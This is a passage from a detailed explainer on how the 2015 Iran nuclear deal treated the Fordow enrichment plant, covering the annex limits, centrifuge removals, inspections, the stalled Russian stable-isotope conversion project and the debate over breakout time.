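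The numbers support the White House's side of this exchange. At the rate the IR-1s reached in 2014, 1,044 of them would have needed about two years to turn 3.5% uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. The deal's 300 kg cap would also have left Iran with only about a quarter of the 3.5% uranium required. Starting with 20% uranium would have cut the time to about six months, but Iran had none left as UF6. Iran also agreed that for 15 years it would not run a plant for turning reactor fuel back into UF6, according to *Uranium*, a chapter of a Belfer Center guide to the final deal.

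Those figures assume that Iran would use only the old machines left in the mountain. It could also bring back the removed machines from storage at Natanz or install better models. Some experts cited in the Belfer Center guide thought reinstalling stored centrifuges, along with other improvements, could shorten Iran's breakout time by a few months or more. The critics were right that the site was easy to reuse, and Iran resumed enrichment there in 2019, after the United States left the deal.

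Defenders also cited inspections. The Belfer Center guide judged that Iran was unlikely to use a declared plant to make weapon-grade uranium for a single bomb, because the IAEA would detect it quickly and other countries would react. This argument is weaker for Fordow than for Natanz, because an attack on Fordow was much less likely to succeed.

Netanyahu objected to the whole approach, telling the US Congress in March 2015 that the emerging deal would not require Iran to demolish a single nuclear facility. Robert Menendez, a Democratic senator who had helped organise the 2012 letter demanding Fordow's closure, also opposed the final deal.

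Supporters of the deal doubted that Iran would ever agree to more. The two sides had already argued about this in The Forward in October 2013. Michael Singh of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, wanted to keep demanding an end to all enrichment because Iran's economy was getting worse and its alternatives were bleak. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, replied that Iran already had 19,000 centrifuges and that the chance of an ideal deal had passed. His organisation backed the framework in *The Lausanne Framework and a Final Nuclear Deal with Iran* (2015).

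Obama also expected international support for the sanctions to weaken if the United States seemed unwilling to settle, because countries such as Japan and South Korea had joined them at considerable expense. Meanwhile, he said, Iran would keep adding centrifuges. Nobody can know whether another year or two of sanctions would have closed Fordow, but Iran had filled both halls with centrifuges while facing demands to close the site, which suggests that waiting was risky.

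Some Iranians thought Zarif had conceded too much. Ebrahim Karkhaneyee, the hardline chairman of the parliament's nuclear committee, published his own fact sheet in April 2015 (Belfer Center, 2015). He wanted 10,000 centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow and a deal lasting no more than five years (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran releases ‘fact sheet’ of nuclear agreement at odds with US version*). The Iranian summary's promise that no site would shut was useful against critics like him.

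### The alternatives

Negotiators could have suspended operations at Fordow and left it intact, as the six powers proposed in early 2013. Iran might have found this easier to accept, but it could have restarted all 2,700 centrifuges as soon as the suspension ended. Conversion at least removed most of them from the underground site.

Another possibility was to remove all the enrichment equipment and let Iran keep the tunnels. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, recommended dismantling Fordow's ability to enrich uranium. This would have met the critics' complaint about the remaining centrifuges and made a restart slower. Iran had taken just over two years to go from bare piping in 2009 to enrichment, and would probably have been faster a second time because it had trained staff and thousands of machines in storage. Removing the equipment would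 therefore have given some extra warning, but it required a concession that Iran had publicly ruled out.

Iran could also have disabled the plant by filling the halls with concrete or collapsing the tunnels. At the Arak reactor, the same deal required Iran to remove the core vessel and fill its openings with concrete, in return for a redesigned reactor. Fordow had no single part whose removal would have disabled it permanently. Iran could replace the centrifuges and pipes, so lasting damage would have meant destroying the halls. Iran would then have lost the shelter it had built the plant to provide, which no new building above ground could have replaced.

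## What exactly did the deal allow and forbid at Fordow?

For 15 years Iran could keep the Fordow plant open with up to 1,044 centrifuges, but it could not have any uranium there. Iran was to use 348 of the centrifuges to make stable isotopes, the non-radioactive forms of an element, and leave the other 696 in place but idle.

The rules are in paragraphs 44 to 51 of E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Annex I*, which sets the deal's nuclear limits. (E3/EU+3 is the deal's name for the six powers and the European Union.) The main text has a shorter version that differs from the annex on one point.

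### No uranium of any kind

Paragraph 45 barred Iran from enriching uranium at Fordow, doing enrichment-related research and development there, or keeping any nuclear material in the plant.

The third ban, on "nuclear material", is wider than the one the negotiators announced in Lausanne in April 2015. They said then that Fordow would hold no "fissile material", which usually means material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. "Nuclear material" also includes thorium, natural uranium, and the depleted uranium left over from enrichment.

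The wording mattered because a centrifuge plant can start from natural uranium. Between January 2014 and October 2015, Iran fed 3,942 kg of natural UF6 into the cascades at Fordow and produced 365 kg enriched up to 5%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2015). If the deal had banned only fissile material, Iran could have argued that it could store natural UF6 next to its centrifuges, and inspectors would have had no clear breach to report until enrichment began.

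The ban on nuclear material at Fordow ruled out tests with depleted uranium, which is useless as bomb material but lets engineers see how a cascade behaves with gas inside. Iran ran such a test for seven weeks in 2015 at its pilot plant at Natanz.

The ban on uranium at Fordow also made the inspectors' job simpler. Bringing in any uranium would be a violation, so they did not need to show how enriched it was or what Iran meant to do with it.

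The ban on enrichment research covered some work that needs no uranium, such as spinning a new centrifuge model to see whether its rotor holds up. Under paragraph 40, Iran could do mechanical tests only at the Natanz pilot plant and at a research centre in Tehran. It could keep only IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow.

### What happened to the 16 cascades

Before the deal, Fordow had 2,710 centrifuges, with eight cascades in each of its two wings. A full cascade there had 174 centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *The August 2012 IAEA Report on Iran* (2012). The deal required Iran to keep six cascades in one wing, remove the other two, and empty the second wing.

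| Cascades | Machines | What Iran had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in the first wing | 348 | Modify them for stable isotopes |
| 2 in the first wing | 348 | Keep them idle |
| 2 in the first wing | 348 | Keep them spinning without uranium until the isotope cascades were ready, then leave them idle |
| **6 kept** | **1,044** | |
| 2 in the first wing | 348 | Remove them |
| 8 in the second wing | 1,318 | Remove them |
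| **10 removed** | **1,666** | |

The figure for the second wing is what remains after subtracting eight full cascades from 2,710. Iran had never quite filled that wing.

The annex does not name the wing that Iran could keep, but it must be Unit 2, where Iran had been enriching uranium. For the isotope work, the parties chose two cascades "that have not experienced UF6 before", which implies that other cascades in the same wing had. Iran had fed uranium into only four of Fordow's 16 cascades, all in Unit 2.

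Those four were probably the ones that Iran kept as they were. Paragraph 46.2 required it to remove the pipes linking the four retained cascades, and Iran had linked the four working cascades in pairs to enrich uranium to 20%. If they were the same four, the ten cascades that Iran took out had never been used, so the removals reduced what Fordow could have produced in future but left in place every cascade that had enriched uranium there.

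### Idle and spinning machines

The two spinning cascades could not enrich uranium because their centrifuges contained no gas. Running them would have shown Iran's engineers whether the motors, bearings and power supply still worked.

In paragraph 6 of the deal's main text, by contrast, the two isotope cascades spin and the other four stay idle. Under the annex, the two spinning cascades are among the four not meant for isotopes. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed on Implementation Day that Iran had followed the annex. Neither version allowed any enrichment, but under the annex the spinning machines were probably ones that had already enriched uranium.

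The two cascades were supposed to stop once the isotope cascades were ready, but the annex set no deadline for that. Iran had still not finished modifying the isotope cascades by November 2019, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019).

Leaving a cascade idle was also a mild restriction compared with what the same annex required at the Natanz pilot plant. Iran could keep one IR-1 cascade in place there only if it took out the rotors, injected epoxy resin into the pipes, and removed the controls and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling. Engineers would have had to rebuild most of that cascade to use it again. The four retained cascades at Fordow kept all their equipment except the pipes that linked them. Once Iran decided to break the deal, it only needed to bring in UF6, connect it to the cascades and run the machines.

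### The pipes between cascades

The annex calls the missing pipes "crossover tandem connections". In August 2012, the IAEA (2012) found four cascades at Fordow working as two linked pairs to enrich uranium from 3.5% to as much as 20%. The links let Iran recover some of the uranium-235 left in the tails.

Even without the links, a single cascade could still enrich uranium from 3.5% to 20%. It would leave more uranium-235 in the tails, though, so Iran would have needed more feed for the same amount of product. Iran had already stopped linking the cascades in January 2014, under the interim agreement, and the IAEA had added surveillance to confirm this. Once the pipes were removed, Iran would have had to reinstall them to link the cascades again, in a hall that inspectors could visit every day.

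Iran had to remove more piping from the two isotope cascades than from the others. It had to disconnect them from the main pipe that supplied UF6 and take out their own UF6 pipework, except for a line that maintained the vacuum. Iran stored this pipework at Fordow under IAEA monitoring, so the parts needed to reverse the change remained on site.

### The equipment that left

Iran had to send the excess centrifuges and equipment to Hall B, the second underground hall of the main Natanz plant, where the IAEA would monitor them continuously. It did this in two stages:

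- **By Implementation Day:** Iran removed the centrifuges, their UF6 pipework, valves and pressure sensors, and the frequency inverters, which control the electricity supply to the centrifuge motors. From the second wing it also removed the stations where operators feed UF6 into the cascades and collect it afterwards.
- **Within another year:** It removed electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps, and also the blocks on which the second wing's centrifuges had stood.

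Iran had a strong reason to finish the first stage quickly, because the other parties would lift sanctions only after the IAEA had verified it. The agency verified the second stage on 15 January 2017, a day before the deadline (Amano, 2017, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran*).

The annex required Iran to remove less equipment from the wing it kept. The removal list for that wing does not include the feed and withdrawal stations or the mounting blocks of the two dismantled cascades. Iran could therefore keep the equipment for putting uranium into the cascades and taking it out, even though it could have no uranium there.

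The deal did not require Iran to destroy anything in Hall B. Iran could take IR-1s out of storage to replace machines that had failed at Natanz or Fordow, once the IAEA had confirmed the failure. Iran could make new IR-1s only if its stock of spares fell to 500, and then only fast enough to keep up with breakdowns. The IAEA would monitor the stored equipment for 15 years to check that Iran used it for nothing else.

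### The isotope work and the spare machines

Paragraph 50 allowed Iran to produce stable isotopes with centrifuges only at Fordow, using no more than 348 IR-1s. Russia was to help convert the two cascades. Iran could also test, modify and balance these IR-1s at centrifuge manufacturing workshops that it had declared and the IAEA was monitoring.

A centrifuge taken out of its cascade still counted toward the limit, so removing one did not make room for another. In August 2016 Iran removed two centrifuges, modified them and set them up separately in the same wing for early isotope research. The IAEA included them in its count, reporting 1,042 centrifuges in the six cascades and 1,044 in all.

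The only practical use of the other four cascades was to supply replacements for isotope machines that failed, which paragraph 49 allowed. About a tenth of IR-1s break down each year, so the 348 isotope machines might need about 520 replacements over 15 years, and the four cascades had 696. But Iran also had thousands of spare IR-1s at Natanz, and spares do not need to be kept in working cascades with piping and power attached. Iran's refusal to let the plant be dismantled is therefore a better explanation for why the four cascades stayed than the need for spares.

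Under the deal, a third of the 1,044 centrifuges at Fordow were for isotopes and two-thirds were on standby, as the Belfer Center guide explains in *Uranium*. Brief accounts can easily make it seem that all of them were for isotopes. For example, Arms Control Today's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says* correctly put the 1,044 machines at Fordow, "which will be converted to an isotope research center", but a reader could assume that every machine would be used in the research.

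### Leftover uranium and daily inspections

A plant that has enriched uranium still contains traces of it after enrichment stops. UF6 reacts with moisture in any air that leaks in, leaving solid uranium compounds inside pipes and centrifuges. Iran had fed more than 5,700 kg of UF6 into the Fordow cascades by the time it stopped in October 2015. It was keeping much of that equipment, and inspectors can detect microscopic particles, so they were bound to find uranium at Fordow even if Iran obeyed the ban.

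Paragraph 51 therefore required the IAEA to establish a baseline, a record of how much uranium from past operations would remain at the site, so that inspectors could compare later findings with it. Without a baseline, Iran could have blamed new contamination on its earlier work, and a government that opposed the deal could have presented uranium left over from that work as proof of cheating.

In 2012 inspectors had already found uranium particles at Fordow enriched to more than 20%, above the level Iran had declared. The uranium in the product cylinder measured 19.2%, and the IAEA concluded that Iran's explanation was "not inconsistent" with its own assessment. The two sides then discussed how to avoid brief rises above the declared level. If inspectors had first found one of those particles after 2016, it would have looked like evidence of highly enriched uranium in a plant that was supposed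 to have no uranium.

Leftover material can also amount to many kilograms. A February 2016 IAEA report, also titled *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), noted Iran's estimate that 20 to 40 kg of enriched uranium could be recovered from the process lines of a plant at Esfahan. That plant turns UF6 into powder for reactor fuel and is not a centrifuge plant, so Fordow's residue may have been much smaller. But the baseline still had to record an amount, because simply noting that the equipment was contaminated would have left room to hide a useful quantity.

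On Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed "all nuclear material" from Fordow, although paragraph 51 assumed that some traces would remain. In practice, the ban applied to any nuclear material beyond the recorded residue. This baseline could not have exposed every new trace of uranium, particularly uranium enriched to the same level as the residue. Renewed enrichment would have been much harder to conceal, because Iran would have had to bring in cylinders of UF6 and connect them to the cascades.

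Inspectors could also visit often enough to notice such work. For 15 years, Iran had to give them regular access to Fordow, daily if the IAEA asked, to monitor isotope production and check for undeclared nuclear material and activities. They had the same right of daily access at Natanz, and they did not need evidence of a violation to request a visit to either plant.

### A research centre without a plan

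Iran's promise in paragraph 44 to turn Fordow into "a nuclear, physics, and technology centre" is much less precise than the limits that follow. It includes no list of laboratories, no budget and no date. International collaboration "will be encouraged" in areas still to be agreed. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion of Fordow*, called the language ambiguous about what the site should become.

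Iran had to inform the Joint Commission in advance of specific projects at Fordow, but paragraph 44 did not give the commission power to approve or reject them. Other parts of the annex did require the commission's approval, for example for Iran to build a prototype of a new type of centrifuge during the first ten years, or to build large shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. The parties still had some control over Fordow projects that depended on foreign equipment, because Iran could import listed nuclear goods only through a procurement process that the commission supervised.

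The ban on nuclear material also limited the nuclear research the centre could do. Scientists there could not have studied even a small sample of natural uranium. They could have worked with radioactive sources such as cobalt-60, which do not count as nuclear material, or done physics experiments that involved no radioactive material.

Iran did not have to create the research centre at Fordow before it received sanctions relief. Annex V, the deal's timetable, listed the paragraphs whose steps the IAEA had to verify by Implementation Day. The list included the paragraphs on uranium, centrifuges and equipment, but not paragraph 44, which covered the research centre. The parties also had no agreed test for deciding when the conversion was complete.

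### How Fordow fitted with the Natanz cap

The deal left Iran with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges in production cascades at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow. Only those at Natanz could produce enriched uranium, because the annex made Natanz the only enrichment site. The Belfer Center guide's cap of 6,104 IR-1s is the sum of these two separate limits. Iran could not have added 500 machines from Fordow to the cascades at Natanz, even though the total would have stayed the same.

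If Iran had broken the Fordow rule by enriching uranium with the machines already there, its enrichment capacity would have risen by between a seventh and a fifth. The 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz could do about 3,600 SWU a year at the rate the machines there reached in 2014. At the same rate, the four unmodified cascades at Fordow could have added about 500 SWU a year, and all six could have added about 740 if the isotope cascades were changed back.

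The cap of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz was to last ten years from Implementation Day, until January 2026. At Fordow, the bans on enrichment and nuclear material, the limits of 1,044 and 348 centrifuges, and the right of daily access were all to last 15 years, until January 2031. The caps on enrichment level and stockpile size were also to last 15 years.

For the last five years, then, Iran could have expanded enrichment at Natanz while Fordow remained closed to uranium. According to the Belfer Center guide, Iran reportedly planned to replace its IR-1s with a few thousand newer IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges by the end of the deal's thirteenth year. These were expected to be three to five times as powerful, so 3,000 of them could have done the work of 9,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. Some of the guide's contributors expected the breakout time to be two to three months by year 15, about the same as before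 the deal, while others thought it could be a few weeks.

Paragraph 44 has no end date, so Iran's promise to make Fordow a research centre did not formally expire. But from January 2031, the deal would no longer have stopped Iran from enriching uranium there with any number and type of centrifuges.

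## Could uranium centrifuges be turned to making stable isotopes?

Uranium centrifuges could be turned to making stable isotopes. A Russian uranium enrichment plant has also produced them since 1971. Under the 2015 deal, Russia was to help Iran convert 348 of Fordow's centrifuges to stable isotope production. The two countries had not finished the conversion when Iran brought uranium back into Fordow in November 2019, and Russia suspended its part of the project a month later.

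### What stable isotopes are for

Stable isotopes do not decay, so they give off no radiation. In medicine they serve mainly as raw material for making radioactive isotopes. An operator puts the stable isotope in a nuclear reactor, or in the beam of a cyclotron (a small particle accelerator), and some of its atoms turn into a radioactive isotope that doctors can use for scans or treatment.

In a reactor, an atom of xenon-124 can absorb a neutron and become xenon-125, which decays within a few days into iodine-125. Doctors implant metal seeds containing the iodine, each about the size of a grain of rice, in prostate tumours. Only about one in a thousand atoms of natural xenon is xenon-124, so a reactor would make very little iodine-125 from the natural gas. The other xenon isotopes would also absorb neutrons and produce unwanted radioactive by-products. Enriching the xenon in xenon-124 first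 reduces both problems.

| Stable isotope | Share of the natural element | What it can become | Medical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-124 | 0.1% | Iodine-123 or iodine-125 | Thyroid and brain scans; implanted seeds |
| Tellurium-124 | 5% | Iodine-124 | PET scans |
| Tellurium-130 | 34% | Iodine-131 | Treating thyroid cancer |
| Molybdenum-100 | 10% | Technetium-99m | Heart, bone and other scans |

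Most of the radioactive products decay too quickly to stockpile. Iodine-123, for example, loses half its activity every 13 hours. The stable isotopes used to make them keep indefinitely, so a single plant can supply reactors and cyclotrons around the world.

Some stable isotopes are used directly in medicine and research. Doctors use carbon-13 in breath tests for stomach problems, and scientists use other isotopes to trace water, soil and nutrients.

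The Fordow project was to make stable isotopes of xenon and tellurium, but news reports often described the product as radioactive. *Russia Suspends Project With Iran Due to Uranium Enrichment*, an Associated Press story (Isachenkov, 2019), reported that Russia was unable to "continue producing radioactive isotopes" at the plant. There is also no sign that production had started.

### How a centrifuge separates them

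An element has to be in a gas before a centrifuge can separate its isotopes. Xenon is already a gas. Tellurium is a solid, so a plant combines it with fluorine to make tellurium hexafluoride, much as it makes UF6 from uranium. Because fluorine has only one stable isotope, any difference in weight between the molecules comes from the tellurium. Calcium forms no suitable gas, so producers have to separate its isotopes in other ways.

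How well the machine works depends on the difference in mass between the molecules. The ratio of light to heavy molecules is greater at the centre of the rotor than at its wall by a factor of

exp(ΔM × v² / 2RT)

where ΔM is the difference in mass per mole, v is the speed of the rotor wall, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Take a wall speed of 330 metres a second, which is reasonable for an early machine like the IR-1, and room temperature. The two kinds of UF6 differ by three mass units, which gives a factor of 1.07. Xenon-124 and xenon-132 differ by eight, which gives 1.19. For neighbours such as tellurium-124 and tellurium-125 it is only 1.02. (The gas also circulates up and down the rotor, which multiplies the effect.)

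The number of isotopes in the feed also affects how many passes are needed. Uranium feed contains essentially two, so one leaves at each end of the cascade. Xenon has nine and tellurium has eight. Xenon-124 is the lightest xenon isotope and tellurium-130 is the heaviest tellurium isotope, so a plant can collect each of them at one end. Tellurium-124 is in the middle and needs at least two passes, one to remove the heavier isotopes and another to remove the lighter ones.

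A cascade built for uranium has to be rearranged to make stable isotopes. Making reactor fuel means raising the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about fivefold. Taking xenon-124 from 0.1% to 99% means raising its ratio to all the other xenon isotopes about a hundred-thousandfold. Xenon-126 is especially hard to remove because it is just as rare as xenon-124 and only two mass units heavier. A xenon cascade therefore needs several times as many stages as a uranium cascade, although it handles far less gas. With a fixed number of centrifuges, engineers have to put fewer machines in each stage and lay new pipes between the stages.

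Iran had to strip the uranium pipework from two cascades at Fordow before they could make stable isotopes. The annex by E3/EU+3 and Iran says this was to prepare them for "a new cascade architecture".

The centrifuges also needed adjustment, according to Financial Tribune's *Iran Joins Elite Heavy Isotope Producers*. A machine tuned for UF6 will not handle xenon in the same way, because xenon is much lighter and spinning presses it less tightly against the wall. At the speed used above, UF6 is more than 2,000 times denser at the wall than at the centre, while xenon is only about 18 times denser.

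### Russia's isotope plant

The idea of making stable isotopes at Fordow came from the Electrochemical Plant at Zelenogorsk, a closed town in Siberia, according to *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists* (Khlopkov, 2025). Anton Khlopkov directs the Center for Energy and Security Studies, a Russian research group. He writes that the dispute over Fordow threatened to block the whole negotiation, because Western governments rejected both enrichment there and a research site for testing advanced centrifuges. Making stable isotopes gave the centrifuges a use that did not involve uranium.

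Zelenogorsk had already made the same change on a much larger scale. It began by enriching uranium for Soviet nuclear weapons and is now fully civilian, according to NTI's *Electrochemical Plant (EKhZ) Production Association*. It added stable isotopes in October 1971, and Khlopkov's list of its products includes xenon and tellurium. Its history shows that isotope production is technically possible and can be a business. But the plant never stopped enriching uranium, so its history doesn't show that isotope production will keep uranium out of a site.

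By 2020 the plant made 110 isotopes of 21 elements and had more than 40% of the world market, according to World Nuclear News' *Electrochemical Plant's revenue from stable isotopes rises by 14%*. Its customers included companies in the United States, China, Germany and France. Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, runs a similar business in the Netherlands.

The market for stable isotopes is small, however. Zelenogorsk's isotope sales in 2020 came to about $20 million. If its market share is measured by value, world sales that year were less than about $50 million. Khlopkov says the parties expected to run the Fordow project commercially. With 348 old centrifuges, Iran could have hoped for only a modest share of this market.

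### The project at Fordow

Russia and Iran presented their plan to the Joint Commission in April 2016. Vladimir Voronkov, Russia's representative at the IAEA, told TASS that building the isotope centre would take about two years. The next month, officials from both countries met in Moscow, and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, announced progress towards an agreement, according to Tasnim's *Rosatom*.

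Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, later signed the isotope agreement on a trip to Russia. He probably signed it in January 2017, because Sputnik's *Russia, Iran Agree on Joint Production of Nuclear Fuel* (2017) dates his work on a related fuel agreement to a visit that month. Kamalvandi said the deal made Iran the fourth producer of such isotopes, after Russia, the United States and Urenco. Iran then had a contract and some early research on two modified centrifuges.

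TVEL, the Rosatom subsidiary that makes nuclear fuel and owns the Zelenogorsk plant, started work on the two cascades in 2017. In August 2018, after the two years Voronkov had allowed, the Russian foreign ministry said the project was "being successfully implemented" (Iran Watch, *Press Release on the Progress of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2018). That December Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, visited Fordow and said work had started with xenon and tellurium. He was satisfied with the progress (Iran Watch, *AEOI's Salehi Visits Fordow Nuclear Complex*, 2018).

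On 6 November 2019 the IAEA found that the two cascades that "are to be modified" for isotopes had "remained unchanged". Iran had disconnected them from the uranium supply before Implementation Day, but the new cascades were still not in place almost four years later. Design work and tests on separate machines may well have advanced in the meantime, so the description "successfully implemented" was not necessarily false. But neither government announced that the project had produced any xenon or tellurium for sale.

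### Why Russia stopped

After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, foreign companies working at Fordow risked American sanctions. The US government protected them with waivers, which it had to keep renewing. When it renewed them on 31 October 2019, it said that the civil nuclear projects in Iran helped "preserve oversight" and stopped Iran from "reconstituting sites for proliferation-sensitive purposes". Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces New Nuclear Violation* reports that five days later three Republicans in Congress, Liz Cheney, Ted Cruz and Lindsey Graham, called for an end to the waivers, arguing that the projects increased the risk of proliferation.

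Iran resumed work with uranium at Fordow the day after that. Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, then announced that the Fordow waiver would end on 15 December.

TVEL suspended the project on 5 December. It said Iran had put UF6 into cascades in the same hall as the isotope cascades, and that traces of it in the air and on equipment would make the isotopes unfit for medical use. TVEL called the work "technologically impossible" until Iran stopped and dismantled the enriching cascades and thoroughly cleaned the hall, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran*.

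On the same day, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said American pressure had "created a difficult environment". He told TASS that the project was "suspended but not stopped" and that Russia needed to study the coming sanctions, as Al-Monitor's *Russia exits nuclear conversion project, but stands by Iran* (2019) reported.

TVEL's explanation is plausible. If a reactor operator irradiated xenon or tellurium that contained uranium, some of the uranium would split and contaminate the product with radioactive fragments. A running centrifuge is sealed, but workers have to open cascades to replace their pipes, so nearby UF6 posed a greater contamination risk during the conversion. The negotiators probably worried about contamination too, since they chose cascades that had never held UF6. Isotope production and uranium enrichment appear to be in separate workshops at Zelenogorsk,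 since Siberian Federal University's *Делегация СФУ посетила Электрохимический завод* (2023) lists them as separate stops on a tour of the plant.

But "impossible" is probably too strong. TVEL had accepted the hall even though it already contained residue from Iran's earlier enrichment. TVEL could also have tried to purify the isotopes or put a barrier between the cascades, although either would have made an already late project more expensive.

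The dates suggest that the project stopped because of sanctions. On 19 November, 13 days after the uranium arrived, the Russian foreign ministry said that Iran's actions had not affected the isotope cascades and that Russian experts were still actively involved in the project. It blamed Washington for the project's "demise" (Iran Watch, *Comment by the Information and Press Department*, 2019). TVEL declared the work impossible just over two weeks later, ten days before the waiver ended. The Zelenogorsk plant had American customers, which gave its owner a reason to avoid sanctions and to keep that motive private.

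Iran accepted the technical explanation. Its atomic energy organisation acknowledged that handling uranium and stable isotopes in one hall was difficult, in Iran Watch's *Mr. Kamalvandi Offers Explanation on Stable Isotopes Project Implementation* (2019). The foreign ministry called the two simultaneous activities the main reason for the suspension, according to IRNA's *Iran Says Russia Not Cooperating in Fordow Due to Technical Difficulty* (2019). Iran's agreement somewhat supports TVEL's account, because the explanation blamed Iran's own decision to enrich. But Iran also had little to gain from accusing Russia of giving in to the United States.

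The contamination problem was probably real, and the end of the waiver probably determined when TVEL stopped. Both resulted from Iran's return to enrichment, though the United States could still have renewed the waiver. Even with a waiver, TVEL would have needed Iran to stop enriching uranium in the hall or agree to an expensive workaround.

### Iran's claim that it could go on alone

Kamalvandi said on 9 December that Iran could technically continue without the Russians, but that "politically speaking, it would be better if Russians stay with us". According to the Crisis Group, he expected them to stay because they were also building power reactors at Bushehr.

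Iran knew how to build and run IR-1s, so it might eventually have designed an isotope cascade itself. But it could not have cleaned the hall while enriching uranium there, so working without Russia would not have solved the problem TVEL described.

Kamalvandi also said that Iran could make stable isotopes without centrifuges, at a new centre it would finish in a few months (Baghishov, 2019, *Iran may produce stable isotopes domestically*). Construction had started in August. ISNA reported in *Fordow nuclear site one of most active nuclear sites of Iran* (2019) that the centre would study methods such as distillation, which separates isotopes by slight differences in how easily they evaporate. Distillation works well for light elements such as carbon and oxygen, but the differences are tiny for heavy ones, so the new centre was not a practical replacement for the xenon and tellurium project.

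The other parties kept supporting the original plan. In early 2020 the Joint Commission expressed "strong support" for Russia's work, according to the International Crisis Group. But in July Iran's ambassador in Moscow said the conditions for resuming that work were "not yet there", according to Interfax's *Iranian ambassador notes absence of conditions to resume stable isotope work*.

By September 2022 all six IR-1 cascades at Fordow, including the two meant for isotopes, were enriching uranium to 20%, according to The Cipher Brief (2022). To restart the project as planned, Russia and Iran would have had to clean or replace the isotope machines, as well as clean the hall.

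### Centrifuge skills and foreign staff

Isotope work would have kept centrifuges and people who could run them inside Iran's best-protected nuclear site. The same engineers can balance rotors, maintain a vacuum and repair cascades whether the gas is xenon or UF6. Salehi said in August 2019 that Fordow's 1,044 centrifuges "can enrich uranium, if it is required", and his total included the 348 machines for isotopes.

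Running a few hundred old centrifuges on xenon for the isotope project would have taught Iran's engineers little more about enriching uranium. They were still enriching it and testing more advanced machines at Natanz, as the deal allowed. They might have learned something from redesigning the cascades, although the Russian foreign ministry said that the United States had calculated the parameters for Fordow. The greater drawback was that the project gave Iran a reason to maintain the plant's power, cooling and trained staff, all of which it would need for uranium, even if the isotope cascades took time to convert back.

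Supporters could reply that a joint project would put Russian engineers in the tunnels and give Iran a reason to keep uranium out. If contamination would ruin the product, Iran could not enrich uranium in the hall without losing the isotope business and its foreign partner. The Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves* described the help with conversion and the uranium ban as a way to "neutralize the risk posed by Fordow".

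The Russian engineers probably did little to help detect violations, because IAEA inspectors could already visit every day. Their presence was more useful as an incentive, since Iran stood to lose its partner if it enriched uranium. Iran did lose its partner in December 2019 after enriching uranium, but the loss was too small to stop it. Al-Monitor judged that the project did not seem very important to any party and that Iran had in effect decided to sacrifice it. Iran may have hoped to avoid the loss, since Kamalvandi said on the day uranium arrived that the 348 machines would still make isotopes.

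A working isotope plant with customers would have been harder to give up. The end of the waiver also weakened Iran's incentive to remove the uranium, because it had less reason to expect that doing so would bring the Russians back.

### The international research centre

The deal also provided for a wider physics and technology research centre at Fordow. Some physics experiments benefit from being under a mountain because the rock shields sensitive detectors from cosmic rays. But in Khlopkov's outline of the conversion, the centre would specialise mainly in medical isotopes, and the isotope project was the only part for which the deal named a foreign partner.

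The parties made much firmer arrangements for redesigning the reactor at Arak than for the research centre at Fordow. For Arak, the annex set up an international working group, required a document assigning responsibilities before Implementation Day, gave the Joint Commission three months to review the final design, and committed the other governments to help Iran obtain equipment and explore funding. It included nothing comparable for Fordow. Work on Arak continued after TVEL left Fordow, with China and the United Kingdom leading the working group.

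Iran expanded Fordow. In December 2018 Salehi opened 10,000 square metres of laboratories, processing space and offices. He also toured a national vacuum laboratory still under construction, a production line for pressure-measuring instruments, and laboratories for composites, ceramics and corrosion. In August 2019 he called Fordow one of Iran's most active nuclear sites and named only one foreign partner, Russia.

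Albright and colleagues saw this expansion, in an above-ground support area a few kilometres from the tunnels, as a threat. They said Iran was improving its ability to build centrifuges there. They thought the new centres would help it make controlled equipment that it otherwise had to import, and called this a loophole in the deal. In a longer extract, which Mosaic published as *Iran Never Converted a Key Nuclear Weapons Site into a Civilian Facility* (2019), they saw "little reason to believe" that Iran had ever intended a meaningful conversion.

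The laboratories could have served civilian industry, but a centrifuge programme also needs vacuum equipment, pressure sensors and strong composites. Iran's intentions are harder to judge. It removed the uranium and two-thirds of the centrifuges, as the deal required, and worked with Russia for more than two years. But it also kept the tunnels ready for enrichment, which the deal allowed. Because the other governments never agreed what the research centre should contain, Iran could fill the site with laboratories that suited its own programme and still say it was building the centre.

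## Why add a rule for one site when centrifuges were already capped?

If the deal had limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges but let it choose where to put them, Iran could have run them all at Natanz, or 4,016 there and the other 1,044 at Fordow. Either way, it would have needed about a year to turn natural uranium into enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. But if Iran had tried this and another country had bombed Natanz, only the second arrangement would have left Iran with working centrifuges, the 1,044 inside the mountain at Fordow.

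A cap on the total number of centrifuges applies regardless of where they are installed. In March 2015, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security told AP that a few hundred centrifuges would not be a huge threat anywhere except Fordow.

### What the caps controlled

The deal's main numerical caps were all ways to lengthen breakout time. The rule for Fordow had a different purpose.

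| Limit | What it did | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s at Natanz | Slowed enrichment | Machines in storage or hidden from inspectors |
| Enrichment to 3.67% | Left over a third of the work to weapon grade undone | A decision to enrich further with the same machines |
| 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Kept the stock below a third of what one bomb needs | A stock that grows if Iran stops exporting the excess |
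| No uranium at Fordow | Kept enrichment out of the plant that was hardest to bomb | Enrichment anywhere else |

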